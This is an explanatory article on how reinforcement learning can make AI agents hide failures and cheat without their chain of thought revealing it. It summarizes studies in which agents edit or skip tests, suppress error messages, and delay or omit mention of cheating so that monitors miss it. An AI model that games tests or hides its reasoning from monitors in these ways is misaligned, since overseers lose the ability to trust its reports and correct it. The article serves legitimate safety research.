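In the 50% case, training selects honest logging once the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. But when CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of working, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the best policy. Training then produces hidden errors if the rater is trusting, or pointless attempts if the rater is suspicious.

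### What the raters believe

The theory assumes that raters have a fixed belief about what probably happened in a run, given their view of it, and usually prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. In the example, the rater never learns that this particular agent hides its errors.

If raters knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. They would recognize every silent log as a hidden failure and correctly value hiding errors at 3.0. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Raters would have to know how the agent behaves before judging its behavior, and training keeps changing that behavior.

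Another approach corrects the training and leaves the raters as they are. If developers knew what raters believe when they see each log, they could account for those beliefs when inferring what the raters value. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF had chosen a wrong policy. The correction produced the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

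It failed in the 50% case above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings show only the average value of the two cases. If the rater thinks both equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the ratings. So does a value of 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success with errors suppressed, and an agent trained on those values would hide its errors. More ratings of the same logs can't show which values are right.

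Real training may go wrong in other ways, because the theory assumes that the learning system gets unlimited comparisons and that what the rater sees depends on what happened, not on what the agent chooses to tell the rater. Agents that write their own reports have more ways to look good than the agent in the example.

### Penalizing bad reasoning

The same incentive can affect the chain of thought if a developer rewards an agent for how its reasoning looks. OpenAI tested this in experiments that Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025).

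The researchers first used GPT-4o to monitor one of OpenAI's most advanced models during its training on programming tasks. The model had found two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. Once the researchers knew about the tricks, they could find every case with a simple text search and score the monitor against the results.

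| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, final outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The reasoning accounted for the difference because the model often wrote out what it was about to do. The monitor caught these cases even though it was worse at programming than the model it monitored. The 95% figure covers only two tricks that people had already identified, so it doesn't measure how many unknown ones the monitor missed.

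In the next experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced agent on tasks that made cheating easy. The agent could edit the tests, though this was against its instructions. A run counted as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This time the monitor read only the reasoning. When the agent's reward depended only on passing the tests, it learned to cheat more and more often. But it wrote about the cheating so openly in its reasoning that halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case.

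The researchers then trained another copy that earned its reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. At first, this copy solved more tasks honestly than the other copy and cheated no more. By the end, it cheated less than the other copy but still at a substantial rate, and by then the monitor detected almost none of its cheating.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives an example from each agent. The unpenalized agent wrote, "This should skip all tests," and added code that skipped them. The penalized agent wrote several paragraphs about why a counter might be increasing too early and which function to correct. It then deleted the test's check on the counter. Its reasoning mentioned only in passing that the test might be "adapted to behavior".

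Baker and colleagues point out that simple cheating, such as deleting the check, could go undetected only because they had withheld the agent's actions from the monitor. They expect complicated cheating to be harder for an agent to carry out without writing about it, at least for now.

They also tried using the monitor as a filter after training. An agent attempted each task up to 32 times, until the monitor accepted an attempt. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalized agent's attempts, so a developer would know something was wrong. The penalized agent always produced an attempt that the monitor accepted, but from about a quarter of the way through training, a rapidly growing share of those accepted attempts involved cheating.

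Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. A company that showed customers the raw reasoning would want to train it to be presentable, so this recommendation gives providers another reason to show summaries instead. Summaries don't remove the pressure completely. If customers read them before choosing between answers, and the developer trains on those choices, training still rewards reasoning that summarizes well. Fixing only the loopholes that a monitor finds could also favor cheating that the monitor misses, though Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this.

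### When the two rewards conflict

Training on the reasoning doesn't always make it misleading. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites research that compares the reward for the reasoning with the reward for the final output and sorts the pairs into three kinds. The date-parser task can illustrate all three.

| Relation | Reward for the output | Reward for the reasoning | Expected effect on the reasoning |
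|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Passing tests the agent can't edit | Stating the leap-year rule correctly | The text stays informative, and the agent may solve more tasks |
| Unrelated | Passing tests the agent can edit | Numbering each step | The agent can still write "3. Skip the test" |
| In conflict | Passing tests the agent can edit | Never mentioning skipped tests | The agent gains most by skipping the test without saying so |

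OpenAI's penalty is of the last kind. The tests rewarded cheating and the monitor penalized writing about it, so the agent could satisfy both by cheating without mentioning it. According to Zhou and Tao, training with conflicting rewards in earlier experiments also suppressed discussion of unwanted behavior without removing the behavior.

A developer has to know what the output reward favors to apply this scheme. A penalty for mentioning skipped tests conflicts with the output reward only if a loophole in the tests lets the model earn reward by skipping them. Developers often learn of such loopholes only because a model writes about using them.

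### Flawed rewards without any penalty

An agent can also learn to cheat without writing about it when nobody grades its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the instructions:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward favored answers that exceeded it.
- The model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, but the reward favored the one written by Gemini over the one by Claude.
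- The model had to write a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on correct rewards. On average, the copies produced the unwanted behavior in 5% of cases, while the models trained on flawed rewards did so in 87%. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reasoning and flagged only 18% of the cases in which these models misbehaved.

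Yan and Hewitt report two versions of g-mean², a score on which random guessing earns about 0.25. The first measures whether the reasoning reveals that a particular answer will break the rules, and it averaged 0.13. The second measures whether the reasoning reveals which reward the model was trained on, and it averaged 0.17. The highest score for any model and task was 0.34. Both averages are below 0.25 because the monitor hardly ever raised an alarm.

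Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a stronger monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, raised the two scores by only 0.09 and 0.12. The reasoning mostly lacked the information a monitor needed. On the task of comparing responses, it rarely mentioned which company's model had written them, so the stronger monitor didn't help at all. On the length task, models planned to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. On the programming task, the reasoning in some training runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

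This happened even without the contradiction between prompt and reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, average scores fell slightly further, though one model reached 0.51 because it listed so many topics that the monitor could predict a long answer.

The scores mostly stayed low while the unwanted behavior became common, although the paper's title refers to degradation. The experiments therefore show that models can learn an unwanted behavior without ever describing it, which is different from learning to hide one they used to admit.

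Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. Another model compared answers that earned high and low rewards and described what the reward seemed to favor. They then repeated the training with that description in half the prompts, so that the model would learn to mention the real goal in its reasoning even when the description was absent. One model then wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution." The monitor flagged 85% of cases, up from 18%, and the two average scores rose to 0.37 and 0.59.

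The remedy makes bad behavior visible, but the models still broke the rules 79% of the time. The remedy also led the monitor to flag some correctly trained models, especially when the task was comparing responses. A developer with an accurate description might do better to correct the reward.

### A quiet monitor after training

After training an agent against a monitor, a developer can't conclude that the cheating has stopped just because the alarms have. If false alarms are negligible, the alarm rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheats multiplied by the share of those runs that the monitor catches. An alarm rate of 1% could come from an agent that cheats in about 1% of runs and nearly always gets caught, or from one that cheats in half its runs and gets caught 2% of the time.

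Zhou and Tao found this ambiguity in an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each programming task had one visible test and a few hidden from the model. The model could cheat by writing a program that just returned the answer the visible test expected. A cheating model can settle on that answer immediately, so the researchers penalized early commitment. They measured this by cutting off the reasoning partway, having a frozen copy of the model answer from there, and checking how often the copy's answer matched the model's final one.

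One version of the penalty cut the reasoning at five points, and the other cut it once, a quarter of the way through. The researchers trained three models with each version, changing only the random seed.

| Penalty | Median suspicion score in each run | Answers that cheated in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0, 0, 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| One cut | 0, 0, 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

A median of zero means that at least half the answers in every run received the lowest possible score. These are suspicion scores, not alarm rates, but a monitor that relied on them would have raised no alarm for most answers in all six runs. The average scores were no better a guide to cheating. With one cut, the model that cheated in 93% of its answers had a lower average score than the two that cheated least.

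The models had learned to delay the decision to cheat. In one run, all 128 sampled answers opened with a similar sentence about reading the test cases carefully, and this filler pushed the decision past the points where the monitor looked.

A different monitor failed for a simpler reason: its good test results came from one point in the text and did not carry over to the point where training used it. The monitor read the model's internal activations, and in advance it had distinguished cheating from honest answers with an AUC of 0.775, the best of the three. The researchers had tested it at the end of the program, but the training software applied it after an added question about honesty. There its score was practically zero from the first recorded step, and all three models trained with it cheated in more than 95% of their answers.

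Three runs per penalty are too few to show how often each outcome occurs. The design also made low scores easy to reach, since it penalized an answer only for committing earlier than other answers to the same task. Running the hidden tests, which were not part of the reward, distinguished the two outcomes.

### Why OpenAI's larger training runs looked better

These results seem to contradict OpenAI's finding that two large reinforcement learning runs did little harm to monitorability, but the experiments rewarded and measured different things.

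| Training | Reward or penalty for the reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, without penalty | None | The monitor caught almost all cheating |
| Baker and colleagues, with penalty | Penalty whenever the monitor objected | The monitor caught almost none |
| Yan and Hewitt | None | The monitor flagged 18% of cases |
| Zhou and Tao | Penalty for settling on an answer early | Same median score with 9% to 94% cheating |
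| OpenAI's two large runs | None intended | Monitorability rose early, then changed little |

OpenAI's large runs did better than its penalized agent because they had no penalty, but that doesn't explain why they also did better than Yan and Hewitt's models. The kind of cheating may matter, since Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work on behavior that requires many steps of thought. Editing tests takes several steps, but a model can make an answer too long or favor one company without planning.

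The rewards also differed. Yan and Hewitt rewarded the wrong behavior throughout training, while a large commercial run presumably combines many tasks whose rewards are mostly right. OpenAI scored its models on a general set of tests, not on any bad habits they had learned from flawed rewards, so the average score could stay level even if a model failed to mention one such habit. Because the rewards differed, the small experiments also don't show that a typical commercial model has become unreadable.

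OpenAI and Anthropic have since both accidentally let the graders that set rewards in training read their models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's May 2026 disclosure that this had happened with some of the AI graders for its recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of runs. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's earlier *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake.

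OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores and that monitorability stayed fairly constant. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no difference in monitorability. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, and its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have raised.

The remaining concern is that the training suppressed rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected runs, and the grader marked down only those runs. That would be about 15 runs in a million, but commercial training is so extensive that even this fraction might exceed all the training in most published experiments on the subject. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while its reasoning on every other subject, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed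 the same. Redwood still considers it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training suppressed such statements.
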